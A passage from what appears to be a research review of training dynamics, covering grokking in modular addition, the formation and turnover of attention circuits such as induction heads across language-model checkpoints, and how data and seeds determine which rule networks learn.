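*A Basin-Selection Perspective on Grokking via Singular Learning Theory* (Cullen, Estan-Ruiz and colleagues, 2026) instead compares the solutions by their local learning coefficients. It derives formulas for two-layer networks whose hidden neurons square their inputs. Each neuron has 2p input weights and p output weights, but making the input weights larger and the output weights correspondingly smaller doesn't change the output. That leaves 3p − 1 directions that affect the output, so in the typical case each distinct neuron adds (3p − 1)/2 to the coefficient, or 46 when p = 31. In this analysis, the general solution has a lower coefficient than the memorised one, so the free-energy formula favours it when both have almost no training loss.

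This explains which solution the network ends up with, but not why it learns the other one first. Unlike in the in-context tasks, the dataset is fixed and both solutions fit it, so a Bayesian learner would prefer the general one from the start. Cullen and colleagues accept this, and use the coefficient to rank the solutions while attributing the timing to the dynamics of training. Their estimates of the coefficient tracked the onset of generalisation in real training runs, so it can be used to monitor the switch but not to predict when it will happen.

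### Which frequencies the network learns

Theories that score finished solutions also have difficulty explaining which frequency a network uses. Since p is prime, multiplying every number by the same non-zero m only relabels the numbers, because ma + mb = m(a + b). This relabelling turns a circuit for one frequency into a circuit for another. On the full set of pairs with one-hot inputs, a fixed score that doesn't depend on the labels must therefore be the same for all single-frequency circuits. It could still favour some combinations of frequencies over others, and Varma and colleagues suggest that combinations differ in efficiency. But we have to look at a network's training to explain why it used frequency 14 and not 15.

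Kunin, Marchetti and colleagues (2025), in *Alternating Gradient Flows*, predict the order of learning in two-layer networks that start from very small weights. Their theory extends the saddle-to-saddle account of linear networks. It divides neurons into active ones, which affect the output, and dormant ones, whose weights are still close to zero. The utility of a dormant neuron is

U = average over inputs of (the neuron's output × the remaining error)

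so a neuron has high utility if making it larger would reduce the error. Training then alternates between two steps:

1. The loss stays flat while each dormant neuron adjusts its weights to increase its utility. Its size grows at a rate that depends on its utility, and the first to become large turns active.
2. The loss drops as the active neurons adjust together until they can't reduce it any further. The remaining error is now different, so the dormant neurons have new utilities.

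Kunin and colleagues applied this to modular addition with a more general input. They represented the number a by a fixed list of p values, shifted along by a places. Such a list is a sum of waves, and some frequencies can be stronger than others. The highest utility available at a frequency is proportional to the cube of its strength, so the network learns the frequencies in order from strongest to weakest. Halving a frequency's strength makes the minimum wait for it eight times as long.

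In one simulation with p = 20, the input contained three frequencies with strengths 10, 5 and 2.5. Each contributes its squared strength divided by p to the loss, so the theory predicts plateaus at 6.56, 1.56 and 0.31 before the loss reaches zero. The predictions closely matched gradient descent. However, Kunin and colleagues' proof that their procedure matches gradient descent covers only diagonal linear networks. For modular addition, they assume that a whole group of neurons becomes active together.

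A one-hot input contains every frequency at the same strength, so this ordering gives no prediction for the networks that Nanda and colleagues studied. Work by He and colleagues explains how the tie between frequencies can break. Each neuron's initial random weights contain every frequency, each with a size and a phase (the position of the wave's peak). While the weights are small, the frequencies grow independently. For each frequency, let D be twice the input phase minus the output phase. The size grows in proportion to cos D, while D moves towards zero.

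A frequency therefore has an advantage in a neuron if it starts large and with D close to zero. The advantage then increases because the input and output weights multiply each other's growth, as the query and key weights did in linear self-attention. One frequency eventually dominates the neuron. He and colleagues call this a lottery because the initial weights determine which frequency dominates.

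Because of the lottery, a network's seed affects its internal structure, but not necessarily its behaviour. In a network with 512 neurons and p = 23, all 11 frequencies won in some neurons, so a different seed would mainly change which neurons carried which frequency. Smaller or more heavily regularised networks may learn different sets of frequencies from different seeds.

He and colleagues begin their analysis by splitting the weights into waves, which presupposes that waves are the right building blocks. Wang, Yao and colleagues (2026), in *Probability-Signature Dynamics*, derive this from statistics of the training data. Knowing a alone says nothing about the answer, since every answer is equally likely. The useful statistic is how b and the answer vary together when a is fixed. In modular addition, the answer is always b shifted along by a places. Shifting a wave changes only its phase,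 so waves are the patterns that every shift preserves. The largest terms in the gradient therefore act on each frequency separately:

rate of change of u ≈ C × w × v* − λu

Here u, v and w are complex numbers that give the size and phase of one frequency in a neuron's weights for a, for b and for the answer, and v* is v with the sign of its phase reversed. C is a constant and λ is the strength of weight decay.

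The first term is a product of two small numbers, so weight decay can overpower it. A neuron grows only if one of its frequencies starts large enough to escape this decay. In Wang and colleagues' experiments, most neurons shrank towards zero, and those that grew were dominated by one frequency. They gave random labels to 10% of the training examples and varied λ:

| Weight decay, λ | Result |
|---|---|
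| 0 | Fits the correct and random labels, with no success on test pairs |
| 0.0001 | Fits nearly all of both, and generalises |
| 0.0005 | Generalises, and forgets the random labels |
| 0.001 | Fails to learn |

The data thus determine that the network learns waves, and the initial weights determine which waves each neuron learns. Wang and colleagues also used the method to predict the frequencies that networks learn for XOR, and found them in experiments. XOR is a better test of the method than modular addition, where researchers already knew the answer.

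### The clock and the pizza

Networks can combine the same waves in more than one way. In 2023, Ziqian Zhong and colleagues distinguished two circuits, which they called the clock and the pizza. The clock is the circuit described above, which adds the two angles. The pizza takes the average of the two points on the circle. The midpoint lies in the direction of the average angle or directly opposite it, so doubling its angle gives the sum. But its distance from the centre depends on how far apart the two points are. The scores for answer c at frequency k are

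clock: cos(2πk(a + b − c)/p)

pizza: |cos(πk(a − b)/p)| × cos(2πk(a + b − c)/p)

With p = 7, a = 0 and b = 3, the extra factor is 0.22 for k = 1. The two points are almost opposite each other, so their midpoint is close to the centre and the score is weak. For k = 2, the factor is 0.90. A pizza network therefore relies on several frequencies, so that every pair gets a strong score from at least one of them.

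Researchers can tell the circuits apart by checking whether the score of the right answer depends on a − b. Zhong and colleagues used a measure that is close to 1 when a − b hardly affects the score. It was 0.85 for a clock network and 0.17 for a pizza network. They found that changing the architecture, the training settings or the seed could change which algorithm the network learned.

The networks in He et al. have a similar factor, cos²(πk(a − b)/p), in the output of each neuron. When all frequencies are equally represented, this factor produces false peaks at 2a and 2b, half as high as the true one. With p = 23, a = 3 and b = 8, the true peak is at 11 and the false ones are at 6 and 16. The network still answers correctly, and larger weights make it as confident as necessary. Two networks can therefore be equally accurate on every pair but use different circuits and rank the wrong answers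 differently.

### Changing the learning rule

In *Grokking Can Be Steered*, Sager, Vilimelis Aceituno and colleagues (2026) investigated whether a network's learning rule affects the circuit it learns. They define a learning rule as a method for working out how each neuron should change, combined with an optimiser that turns this signal into weight updates. Their standard rule was backpropagation, the usual way of computing gradients, with the Adam optimiser. They trained networks with two hidden layers of 256 neurons on 60% of the pairs for p = 31.

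Sager and colleagues compared backpropagation using Adam with deep feedback control, in which a controller pushes the network's output towards the target and each layer learns from the resulting change in its activity. Both rules produced networks that generalised, but the networks trained by backpropagation needed an average of 6.7 of the 15 possible frequencies to reach 95% of their full accuracy, while those trained by deep feedback control needed 9.3. From the sizes of the outgoing weights, Sager and colleagues also estimated that about 154 neurons in the first hidden layer were effectively in use after backpropagation, compared with about 235 after deep feedback control.

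These two rules differ in many ways, so Sager and colleagues also tested a smaller change. They kept backpropagation and Adam but rescaled the gradients so that every first-layer neuron received a signal of the same size. The effective number of neurons rose from 154 to 254, and the networks depended on more frequencies. When only the six strongest input frequencies were kept, the standard networks were 86% accurate and those trained with rescaled gradients were 69% accurate.

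Weight decay explains most of this difference. A neuron stays in use if its gradient is large enough compared with the decay of its weights. Under the standard rule, some neurons receive weak gradients and fade during the delay before generalisation. When Sager and colleagues kept the gradients unchanged and adjusted the decay of each neuron instead, they got the same spread of neurons.

Every rule that led to generalisation produced the same kind of algorithm, a clock-like circuit that scored between 0.97 and 0.99 on Zhong and colleagues' measure. The pizza-like factor didn't appear, possibly because these networks had a different architecture from He and colleagues'.

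The efficiency theory doesn't explain why the standard and rescaled networks in this experiment learned different circuits. They had almost the same parameter norm (26.1 and 26.7) and almost the same average lead for the right answer (5.0 and 5.2). Since they were about equally efficient, the difference in circuits came from the learning rule.

When Sager and colleagues switched a standard network to the rescaled rule after it had generalised, its neurons spread out within about 300 epochs, while its test accuracy stayed above 98%. The circuit followed the rule in use at the time rather than the history of training. A closed-form account could therefore work if it included the learning rule, but its measure of a good solution would then depend on that rule as well as on the solution.

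The difference also affected how quickly the networks learned a new task. Networks trained from scratch on modular subtraction took 1,410 epochs to reach 90% accuracy. Standard networks that had already learned addition took 640, largely because they could use neurons that addition had left unused. Rescaled networks took 1,540, even though the two kinds of network performed almost equally well on addition.

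### The time of the switch

The theories above answer different questions, so evidence for one is often not evidence against another:

| Account | Kind of solution | Frequencies | Time of the switch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Varma and colleagues | General above a critical amount of data | No specific prediction | No prediction |
| Cullen and colleagues | General, because its coefficient is lower | No prediction | Left to training dynamics |
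| Kunin and colleagues | Waves | Strongest in the input first | Times of the drops in loss, when training on all pairs |
| He and colleagues | One wave per neuron | Set by initial sizes and phases | Stages, but no date |
| Wang and colleagues | Waves, from the statistics of the data | Set by initial weights | No prediction |

Weight decay sets one of the timescales. With Nanda and colleagues' settings, a weight that receives no gradient shrinks by 0.1% per epoch, or by a factor of e in about 1,000 epochs. Circuit formation takes 8,000 epochs, about eight times as long. With a tenth of the weight decay, the same shrinkage would take about 10,000 epochs. *Same features, different encodings* (Manning-Coe, Gliozzi and Stapleton) reports that weights typically decay exponentially during the plateau, and that the time to grok seems to follow a power law in the strength of weight decay over more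 than four orders of magnitude.

But the delay also depends on the learning rule. In Sager and colleagues' experiments, it was 520 to 610 epochs with deep feedback control, 1,120 to 1,350 with backpropagation and Adam, and more than 12,000 with the Shampoo optimiser. Some rules, including one that uses only the sign of each gradient, fitted the training data but hadn't generalised after 15,000 epochs. The delay also grows extremely quickly as the training set shrinks, which Varma and colleagues say their theory doesn't explain.

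*Statistical Vignettes on the Grokking Phenomenon* (Gning and Dohmatob, 2026) derives the length of the delay in a much simpler problem. Each input has one informative feature, equal to the label (+1 or −1) times a small number ε, and many features that are random noise. The model multiplies the informative feature by a product of two weights, uv, and each noise feature by a single weight. The noise weights quickly fit most of the training labels by chance. The informative part, θ = εuv, follows the same S-shaped curve as a direction in a linear network and takes a time of order 1/ε to learn, so halving ε roughly doubles the delay.

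This model can grok without weight decay, because the informative feature is slow to learn even when nothing penalises the noise weights. Too much weight decay prevents generalisation altogether. The final value of θ is

1 − λ / (εq)

or zero if this is negative, where q is the share of the training labels' variance that the noise features can't fit. With 400 examples and 360 noise features, q is about 0.1. If λ is 0.001, θ ends at about 0.9 when ε is 0.1, but at zero when ε is 0.01. The predicted times closely matched simulations, but the formula doesn't carry over directly to modular addition. There the inputs contain no single informative feature, and the network has to build the waves and combine them before it can generalise.

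## Attention circuits tracked through language-model training

Unlike for Gning and Dohmatob's simple problem, there is no formula for when a language model will form a particular circuit, so researchers search for circuits in the model's saved checkpoints. In the small networks of the last two sections, later solutions often replaced early ones. If this also happens in language models, we may learn little from an early checkpoint about how the finished model works.

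### Induction heads

The best-known circuit in language models continues repeated patterns. Models read text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. If token B followed token A earlier in the text, the circuit makes B more likely when A appears again. For example, in an article that has mentioned "Marta Kowalska", it raises the probability of "Kowalska" after the next "Marta".

The circuit needs attention heads in two layers, because nothing about B itself shows which token came before it:

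1. A previous-token head attends from each token to the one before it and copies that token's identity forward. The model's representation at B then includes the fact that A came first.
2. In a later layer, an induction head at the second A attends to the position whose preceding token was A. That position holds B, and the head copies B to the output.

The second head can't find B until the first one works. Catherine Olsson and colleagues reported in 2022 that induction heads form during a short period of training, when the loss curve has a bump and the model suddenly gets better at using its context. In the account that grew out of this work, the heads then persist for the rest of training.

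### Measuring a circuit at each checkpoint

The easiest way to follow a circuit is to measure where each head attends. Xu (2026), in *When Do Attention Circuits Form?*, used 2,000 sequences of random tokens, each with a pair AB in the middle and a second A at the end. Xu divided each head's attention from the second A to a target position by its attention to other positions. A head counts as an induction head if this ratio is at least 50 when the target is B. Researchers can run this test on every head at every checkpoint, but it doesn't show whether the model uses what the head copies.

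To test that, they intervene. In ablation, they replace a component's output with zero or with its average over many inputs, then measure how much the model's performance suffers. Yao, Boguraev and colleagues (2026), in *The Emergence and Sparsification of a Syntactic Circuit*, combined ablation with a second test. They studied subject-verb agreement, where "The key to the cabinet" should continue with "is" and "The keys to the cabinet" with "are". Let G be the average logarithm of the ratio between the probabilities of the right and wrong verbs for the first sentence of each pair, and let G′ be the average log-ratio of the same two verbs after the second sentence. Then

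necessity = (G − G after ablation) / G

sufficiency = (G − G after swapping) / (G − G′)

Swapping means giving the component the activity it has when the model reads the other sentence. If the component carries all the information about grammatical number, the model should now choose the other verb.

In a fully trained Pythia model with 1 billion parameters, G was 3.48, so the right verb was typically about 32 times as likely as the wrong one, and G′ was −3.48. Yao and colleagues identified a circuit of 18 neurons and one attention head. Ablating the circuit reduced G to 0.76, a necessity of 78%, and swapping its activity moved G to −2.29, a sufficiency of 83%.

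Testing heads one at a time can miss a circuit spread across many heads. Gao and Gao (2026), in *A Circuit for In-Context Learning*, studied how models use made-up words to label sentences after seeing a few labelled examples in the prompt. In a 4-billion-parameter model, about ninety heads retrieve the right label. Ablating any one of them reduced the log-probability advantage of the right label by at most 0.09, but ablating twenty together reduced it by 0.74.

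### Finding stages without choosing a circuit

These methods require researchers to know what they are looking for. Hoogland, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *The Developmental Landscape of In-Context Learning*, instead divided training into stages using the local learning coefficient, the measure of complexity from singular learning theory. They trained a two-layer language model with about 3 million parameters, estimated the coefficient at many checkpoints, and treated its plateaus as the boundaries between stages:

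| Stage | Last step | Change in loss | Change in coefficient |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 900 | −2.33 | +26.4 |
| 2 | 6,500 | −1.22 | +22.5 |
| 3 | 8,500 | −0.18 | −1.6 |
| 4 | 17,000 | −0.40 | +8.6 |
| 5 | 50,000 | −0.34 | +1.8 |

They also plotted the path of the model's outputs during training, much as Carroll and colleagues later did for in-context regression. This path had distinctive geometric features at about 7,000 and 17,700 steps, close to two of the stage boundaries. The agreement suggests that the stages are not just a side effect of how they estimated the coefficient, although they trained only one language model.

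In four of the five stages, the loss fell while the coefficient rose, which is the trade-off in the free-energy formula. In the third stage, both fell. A solution with a lower loss and a lower coefficient has a lower free energy for any amount of data, so the formula does not explain why the model reached it only after 6,500 steps. The model may first have needed something that formed in the second stage. But the coefficient fell by only 1.6, so this is weak evidence that the order of training matters.

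### Induction heads that join and leave

Xu applied the attention test to checkpoints of three models that each use about 1 billion parameters per token. One of them, OLMoE, is a mixture-of-experts model, so each token passes through only some of its 7 billion parameters.

| Model | Tokens in training | Final induction heads | Two-thirds of them present by | Overlap of first and final sets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
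| Pythia 1B | 300 billion | 3 | 6 billion tokens (2%) | 0.33 |
| OLMo 1B | 3,048 billion | 3 | 10 billion tokens (0.3%) | 0.33 |
| OLMoE 1B-7B | 5,117 billion | 4 | 41 billion tokens (0.8%) | 0.29 |

The first set contains the heads that pass the test at the first checkpoint where any head does. Its overlap with the set of final heads is the number of heads in both sets divided by the number in either. Most of the final heads appear early, but the overlap is still low because some early heads drop out and some final heads join late.

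The two strongest early induction heads in OLMoE had ratios of 165 and 156, which fell to 3 and 1 by the end of training. One of Pythia's two strongest fell from 164 to about the threshold of 50, while another head, absent at first, reached 113. In OLMo no heads dropped out. Its overlap is low only because other heads joined later, which is compatible with early circuits surviving.

Heads that stopped passing the attention test didn't always stop contributing. When Xu ablated the three Pythia heads that later dropped out, accuracy on the random sequences fell by 10.2 percentage points at the early checkpoint but didn't fall at the final one. These heads had become attention sinks, which attend to the first token whatever the text contains. In OLMoE, ablating the corresponding heads still lowered accuracy by 4.0 points at the end. The two strongest had changed roles within the circuit, which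 the test didn't detect. They now attended from each token to its earlier copy, which also helps the model continue a repeated pattern. One of them still contributed 3.1 points by itself, although the final model got only about 4% to 5% of these sequences right.

Attention sinks were much more durable. Every head that became a sink remained one, and the number of sinks grew from 7 to 63 in Pythia, from 11 to 202 in OLMo and from 4 to 176 in OLMoE. Whether early structure survives therefore depends on what kind it is, even within one model.

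The exact overlaps are uncertain because the circuits are so small that one head can change the figure considerably, and because Xu had only one training run of each model. The threshold is also somewhat arbitrary. At the end of training, 33 of Pythia's 128 heads attended to B more than random variation would explain, but only three were in the final circuit. Still, the overlap stayed between 0.2 and 0.5 for thresholds from 30 to 100, so the turnover itself seems real.

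An early checkpoint can contain signs of a head's later role. In the strongest of Pythia's final induction heads, the number of dimensions effectively used by the output rose from about 3 to 27 by 0.5 billion tokens. The induction pattern was still absent at 1 billion tokens and first appeared in the 6-billion-token checkpoint. But the number of dimensions also rose in the heads that later dropped out, so it can't be used to predict which heads will last.

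### Agreement stays while its circuit changes

Yao and colleagues tracked how well the 1-billion-parameter Pythia model and ten runs of the 410-million-parameter version with different seeds handled subject-verb agreement during training. They counted a pair of sentences as correct only if the model preferred the right verb in both. At step 512, every model got less than 2% of pairs right because it preferred singular verbs whatever the subject. By step 2,000, the median accuracy of the ten smaller models was 96.9%. After the remaining 141,000 steps, it was lower, at 91.7%.

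The circuit kept changing. In the larger model, two heads in layer 15 carried almost all the information about number at first. By step 18,000, a head in layer 13 had become the most important, and it stayed the most important from then on. None of the eleven models had the same three leading heads at step 2,000 as at the end of training.

The neurons were more stable. At each checkpoint, Yao and colleagues ranked the neurons at the subject by their estimated influence and counted how many they needed for both necessity and sufficiency to reach 50%. This count generally fell after the models had learned agreement and levelled off around halfway through training. In the larger model, it fell from 42 at step 8,000 to 21 at step 18,000, then rose to 41 at step 50,000. But 18 of the 21 neurons from step 18,000 were still in the final set. Many of the neurons kept carrying whether the subject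 was singular or plural but began to send this information through the new head.

Two of the ten smaller models needed many more neurons again late in training, at the same time as their loss suddenly spiked. These were the only runs with such spikes. A disturbance long after the model had learned agreement could therefore reorganise the circuit.

Yao and colleagues compare the shrinking circuit to grokking, in which a smaller, more general solution replaces the first one. The comparison fits a closed-form account in which some pressure towards simplicity continues after the model has learned the task. However, the researchers didn't test why the circuit shrank. They suggest that the early circuit forms from whatever features happen to be useful and then acts as a scaffold for the sparser one. If so, predicting the final circuit would require following how it formed.

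These results match earlier work by Tigges and colleagues (2024), who followed four tasks, including subject-verb agreement, through the training of Pythia models. According to Yao and colleagues, that work found that the algorithm stayed stable while the circuit's components and size could change. In the agreement circuit, neurons detect the subject's number, a head carries it forward, and later neurons favour the matching verb. Circuits from early and late in training can both work this way while using different heads.

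### A short final phase with a large effect

Changes can also come at the very end of training. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (Li and Subramani, 2026) examined checkpoints of OLMo-2 1B. The model's developers trained it on about 4 trillion tokens, then on about 51 billion tokens of selected data while lowering the learning rate.

One of the tasks was to identify an indirect object. After "When Ana and Tom sat down, Tom passed the salt to", the model should predict "Ana", the name that appears only once. Li and Subramani ablated the circuit for this task and, separately, a random set of components of the same size. They defined necessity as how much more accuracy the model lost without the circuit than without the random set, as a share of its normal accuracy. Necessity was 50% to 70% from 9 billion tokens to the end of the main phase, but only 9% to 13% after the final phase.

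The final phase used little more than 1% as much data as the main one, so a circuit's importance can stay roughly the same for most of training and still fall at the end. But the fall in necessity doesn't show that the model switched to a different algorithm. After the final phase, different sentences had fewer important components in common, so the computation may have become harder to capture in one fixed circuit. The comparison with random components is also hard to interpret in such a small model, because ablating even a few of its 272 heads and blocks can greatly reduce accuracy. On most of the other tasks, accuracy was near chance during the main phase, so Li and Subramani couldn't check whether the circuits for those tasks changed in the same way.

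### The order in which parts form

The order in which a circuit's parts appear may be more regular than the choice of heads. Gao and Gao found that three abilities behind their labelling task appeared in a fixed order across checkpoints of two OLMo-2 models:

1. The model copies a label that has appeared more than once in the prompt.
2. When no label has repeated, the heads that retrieve labels attend to the start of the prompt, so the model favours no label.
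3. The retrieving heads select the labels of examples that belong to the same class as the new sentence.

The model with 1 billion parameters never reached the third step and never learned the task. Gao and Gao explain the order by the dependencies between the parts. Holding back a copying mechanism is useless before the mechanism exists, and heads can't match classes until other heads have recorded each example's class. A step-by-step account requires this kind of reasoning, but if the dependencies force every run into the same order, the result will not depend on the details of a particular run. Dependencies also don't guarantee that each part will form. When Gao and Gao trained a small transformer from scratch, it learned to hold back retrieval only if the training penalised retrieving a label.

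A model can get worse at a task when one part forms before another. Dahiya and Blondin (2026), in *Copying Before Suppression*, tracked the indirect-object task in Pythia models. At step 2,000, the 160-million-parameter model ranked the right name above the repeated one in only 31.7% of prompts, below the 50% expected by chance. Accuracy later rose to nearly 100%. The model's loss on ordinary text kept falling during the dip, so the dip was not visible in the loss curve.

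Dahiya and Blondin found that some heads were already copying the repeated name to the output, while the head that suppresses this name in the finished model gave it less than 1% of its attention. Replacing the copying heads' outputs with averages from prompts without a repeated name moved the model's preference towards the right answer. In another experiment, replacing the internal activity at the name's second mention with random values helped the model during the dip but hurt it at the end of training.

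The researchers also copied the parameters of the fully trained suppressing head into the model from early in training. In three Pythia models of different sizes, this change alone produced 35% to 68% of the total improvement from training. Much of the network could evidently use the head before it had formed.

The dip also appeared in all nine further runs of the 160-million-parameter model, which differed in seed, data order or initial parameters. A theory that follows training should therefore be able to predict it. Someone who examined only the finished model would miss the dip, because by then the suppressing head outweighs the copying.

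### When two circuits are the same

Many early circuits don't survive if we require them to use the same heads. If we only require them to perform the same steps, the agreement circuit probably survives, and so do many others.

Requiring two circuits to use the same heads is often too strict. Two heads in a layer can trade places without affecting the network's function, so a head's number has no meaning. Gao and Gao found the same kinds of component doing the labelling task in three models from different developers, with different heads in each role. However, the move from layer 15 to layer 13 in Pythia's agreement circuit changed more than a head's number, because the new head receives its input earlier and more layers can use its output.

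Requiring only the same steps has the opposite problem, because a loose enough description will fit almost any circuit. Different tools for finding circuits also give different results. Li and Subramani applied two standard methods to the same finished models and tasks. The two methods' circuits overlapped by only 0.23 on average when the components were heads and whole blocks of neurons. Circuits that one of the methods found for two different tasks overlapped by 0.56. Xu used the same test throughout training, so differences between methods can't explain that turnover. But comparing an early circuit from one study with a late circuit from another would tell us little.

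The size of a circuit's components also affects how specific the circuit is to its task. With one of the methods, ablating a task's own circuit of heads and blocks reduced accuracy by only 0.7 percentage points more than ablating another task's circuit. A coarse circuit could persist through training simply because the model uses those components for almost everything. Circuits of individual neurons were much more specific, with a difference of 29.4 points, but they varied greatly from one example to the next. Evidence that a circuit is stable is most convincing when its components also matter more for its own task than for others.

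Turnover among attention heads counts against the claim that early circuits survive, one of the claims that Hebbar and Hubinger group together. But a model could replace most of its heads and still end up with a solution that depends on its seed, so researchers also have to compare runs. In Yao and colleagues' study, models trained from ten seeds learned agreement at about the same time and to similar accuracy, and each used a small set of heads late in the network. Xu notes that different seeds of a smaller model used different heads for the same task. For these simple language skills, path dependence therefore looks low if we compare the models' behaviour or the roles of their components, but high if we compare which heads they use.

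Suppose a developer had built a monitor that read the subject's number from what was Pythia's main agreement head at step 2,000. The monitor would have been reading the wrong head for most of training, even though the model's behaviour hardly changed. But someone who only wanted to know whether the model would learn agreement could have stopped at step 2,000.

### Early changes to the training data

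Changing the data early in training tests path dependence more directly than watching a single run. Chen, Cheng and colleagues did this in *What Should Data Teach?* (2026) with a language model of about 1.5 billion parameters. They wanted to speed up the formation of a circuit similar to an induction circuit, which links neighbouring tokens, matches the current context to an earlier one and carries the right value forward.

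The researchers estimated how much each training example would help the components that do the matching, and filled the first 1.2 billion tokens of training with the best examples. Training then continued normally up to 100 billion tokens. A comparison model trained on the same data overall, but without the selected start. The first model reached the comparison model's final validation score after 82 billion tokens and was still ahead at 100 billion in every type of text, so changing the first 1.2% of training had an effect that lasted to the end.

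The order of the examples mattered as well as their selection. In models with 160 million parameters, Chen and colleagues kept the set of examples fixed and changed only their order. Training first on examples that exercised linking and matching together, then mainly on examples that exercised matching, worked better than mixing the two kinds or reversing the order. The benefit appeared on mathematics, code and the overall score, but not on web text.

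A separate comparison used two sets of examples, one chosen using a checkpoint from when the circuit was forming and the other using a checkpoint from the end of training. The model learned faster from the first set. The data that best help to build a circuit therefore differ from the data that matter most to the finished one. A theory based only on the finished circuit would not account for this difference.

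Different heads were most involved in the circuit at different points as it formed, so the lasting benefit probably didn't depend on keeping particular heads in place. In another experiment, with a 350-million-parameter model, training the circuit early also made new facts easier to learn later. This suggests one way the effects of an early intervention could last even if the original circuit changes, because the intervention has helped the model learn other things in the meantime.

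However, a lasting lead doesn't prove that the two models would have ended up with different solutions. The lead of 18 billion tokens is fifteen times the length of the selected prefix, but loss falls so slowly late in training that a small difference in loss can correspond to billions of tokens. The comparison model might have caught up with further training. Validation scores can't show whether the leading model learned different rules or the same rules sooner, because either can improve its predictions of ordinary text. Researchers would need to test both models on inputs for which the rules give different answers.

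## Training data that fit more than one rule

To find out which rule a model has learned, researchers can train it on data that fit two rules equally well, then test it where the rules give different answers. The classic example is forming questions in English. "The dog can bark" becomes a question when "can" moves to the front. A learner who has seen only simple sentences like this could conclude either that the first auxiliary verb (a helping verb such as "can" or "does") moves or that the main clause's auxiliary moves. For "The dog that can't swim can bark", moving the main clause's auxiliary gives "Can the dog that can't swim bark?", while moving the first auxiliary gives "Can't the dog that swim can bark?"

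Linguists have long argued about this example. Noam Chomsky claimed that children rarely hear sentences that rule out the first-verb rule, yet all of them learn the main-verb rule, which would suggest an innate bias towards rules based on sentence structure. Researchers can control exactly which sentences a neural network sees.

### Moving the first verb or the main verb

In *Does syntax need to grow on trees?*, McCoy, Frank and Linzen (2020) trained recurrent networks, which read a sentence one word at a time. Every question in the training data fitted both rules. The researchers also trained the networks to copy statements unchanged, including ones like the statement about the dog that can't swim. In the final test, they scored only the first word of each question, because the networks often made unrelated mistakes later in the sentence.

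They tried three kinds of recurrent unit, with and without attention to earlier words. For each design, the table gives the median, over 100 seeds, of the share of test questions that began with the main verb's auxiliary.

| Recurrent unit | No attention | Attention by position | Attention by content |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simple | Failed the basic task | 43% | 64% |
| GRU | 1% | 78% | 17% |
| LSTM | 2% | 5% | 1% |

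These design choices have no obvious connection to grammar, but they changed which rule the networks preferred. One difference is that a GRU keeps its internal values between −1 and 1, while an LSTM's memory has no such limit. Adding the limit to the LSTM with attention by position raised its score from 5% to 43%, and removing it from the matching GRU lowered the score from 78% to 54%. McCoy and colleagues suggest that unlimited values make it easier to count words, and therefore to learn a rule based on position.

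A closed-form account could allow for this by giving each architecture its own prior. It could also allow for some variation between seeds. Simple networks with content-based attention scored from 17% to 90% across seeds, but a learner that sampled from a Bayesian posterior would also vary if both rules had a reasonable probability.

Transformers at first seemed to firmly prefer the first-verb rule, but this result depended partly on when the researchers stopped training. In *Transformers Generalize Linearly* (2021), Petty and Frank found a median score of 0.03%, with almost no variation between seeds. In *How poor is the stimulus?* (2023), transformers and LSTMs trained on speech addressed to children both followed the first-verb rule more consistently over ten runs. Shikhar Murty and colleagues showed in 2023 that transformers could switch to the main-verb rule if training continued long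 after they had mastered the training task.

### Sentences that change the rule

Qin, Saphra and Alvarez-Melis (2024), in *Sometimes I am a Tree*, investigated how the copied statements affect the choice of rule. They trained six-layer transformers for 300,000 steps, with 50 seeds for each dataset. The questions were always the same, and every run learned to form them perfectly. Only the statements differed:

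- With no statements to copy, none of the 50 runs learned the main-verb rule.
- With statements whose extra clause comes at the end, such as "The dog can see the cat that can't swim", none did either.
- With statements whose extra clause separates the subject from its verb, the runs strongly favoured the main-verb rule.

Ahuja, Balachandran and colleagues (2024), in *Learning Syntax Without Planting Trees*, had already found that removing the copying task greatly reduced use of the main-verb rule. Qin and colleagues' comparison shows that the type of statement matters, since copying alone didn't help. Their explanation is that a model has to predict each word of the statement, including verbs that must agree with a subject several words earlier. A model that uses only nearby words would need a separate pattern for each length of clause, whereas one that represents the sentence as a tree can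 use the same method for all of them. It can also use the tree to find the main verb of a question.

Qin and colleagues then mixed the two types of statement. They tested each model every 2,000 steps on questions where the rules give different answers, and measured instability as the average size of the change in accuracy from one test to the next. A run that stays at 0% or 100% has an instability of 0, while one that alternates between 20% and 70% has an instability of 0.5.

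Whatever the mixture, every stable run used the main-verb rule for all or none of the test questions. When 10% of the statements had the extra clause at the end, runs with different seeds behaved differently. Some settled on the main-verb rule, some settled on the other rule, and others kept switching between the two, some even after the learning rate had fallen. Training loss and accuracy on ordinary questions were stable and similar in every run, so they revealed none of these differences.

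Small changes to the mixture had large effects. When all the statements separated subject and verb, replacing 1% of them (500 of 50,000) with the other type made models much less likely to learn the main-verb rule. When only 1% of the statements separated subject and verb, models consistently learned the first-verb rule. With no such statements, they followed neither rule and scored about 25%, roughly what guessing would give.

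The results also depended on how many sentence structures appeared among the separating statements. With fewer than 5, the models were stable but applied the main-verb rule only to structures like those they had copied. With about 5 to 20, many runs were unstable. With 50 or more, the models reliably learned the main-verb rule for all sentences.

These results support one claim that Hebbar and Hubinger included in path dependence, that outcomes fall into distinct clusters. They count against another, that the final model can be predicted from a half-trained one. On the original dataset, all the runs followed the first-verb rule once the training loss had levelled off, but many later moved away from it.

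Ahuja and colleagues explain the main-verb rule with a Bayesian argument that it is the simpler description of the data. Qin and colleagues object that this doesn't explain why models learn the rule second or why runs with different seeds learn different rules. If the two rules had almost equal posterior probabilities, that might explain why some runs keep switching between them, but not why other runs on the same data settle on opposite rules and stay there. The probabilities would also have to be very close, because a difference of ten bits gives odds of about 1,000 to 1.

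### Equal scores on the standard test

The data in these experiments were artificial, and the researchers had deliberately left out the sentences that would distinguish the rules. McCoy, Min and Linzen (2019), in *BERTs of a feather do not generalize together*, found a similar split with ordinary training data. They further trained BERT, a language model from 2018, 100 times to judge whether one sentence implies another. Each run started from the same pretrained weights, and they changed only the order of the examples and the initial weights of a small classifier on top.

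On the standard test, all 100 models scored between 83.6% and 84.8%, and on average two models gave the same answer to 93.1% of the questions. The researchers then used a diagnostic test to check whether the models relied on the shortcut of assuming that a sentence implies any other sentence made from the same words. This shortcut works for many ordinary examples, but "The lawyer thanked the judge" doesn't imply "The judge thanked the lawyer". On pairs like this, with subject and object swapped, accuracy ranged from 0% to 66%, compared with 50% for guessing.

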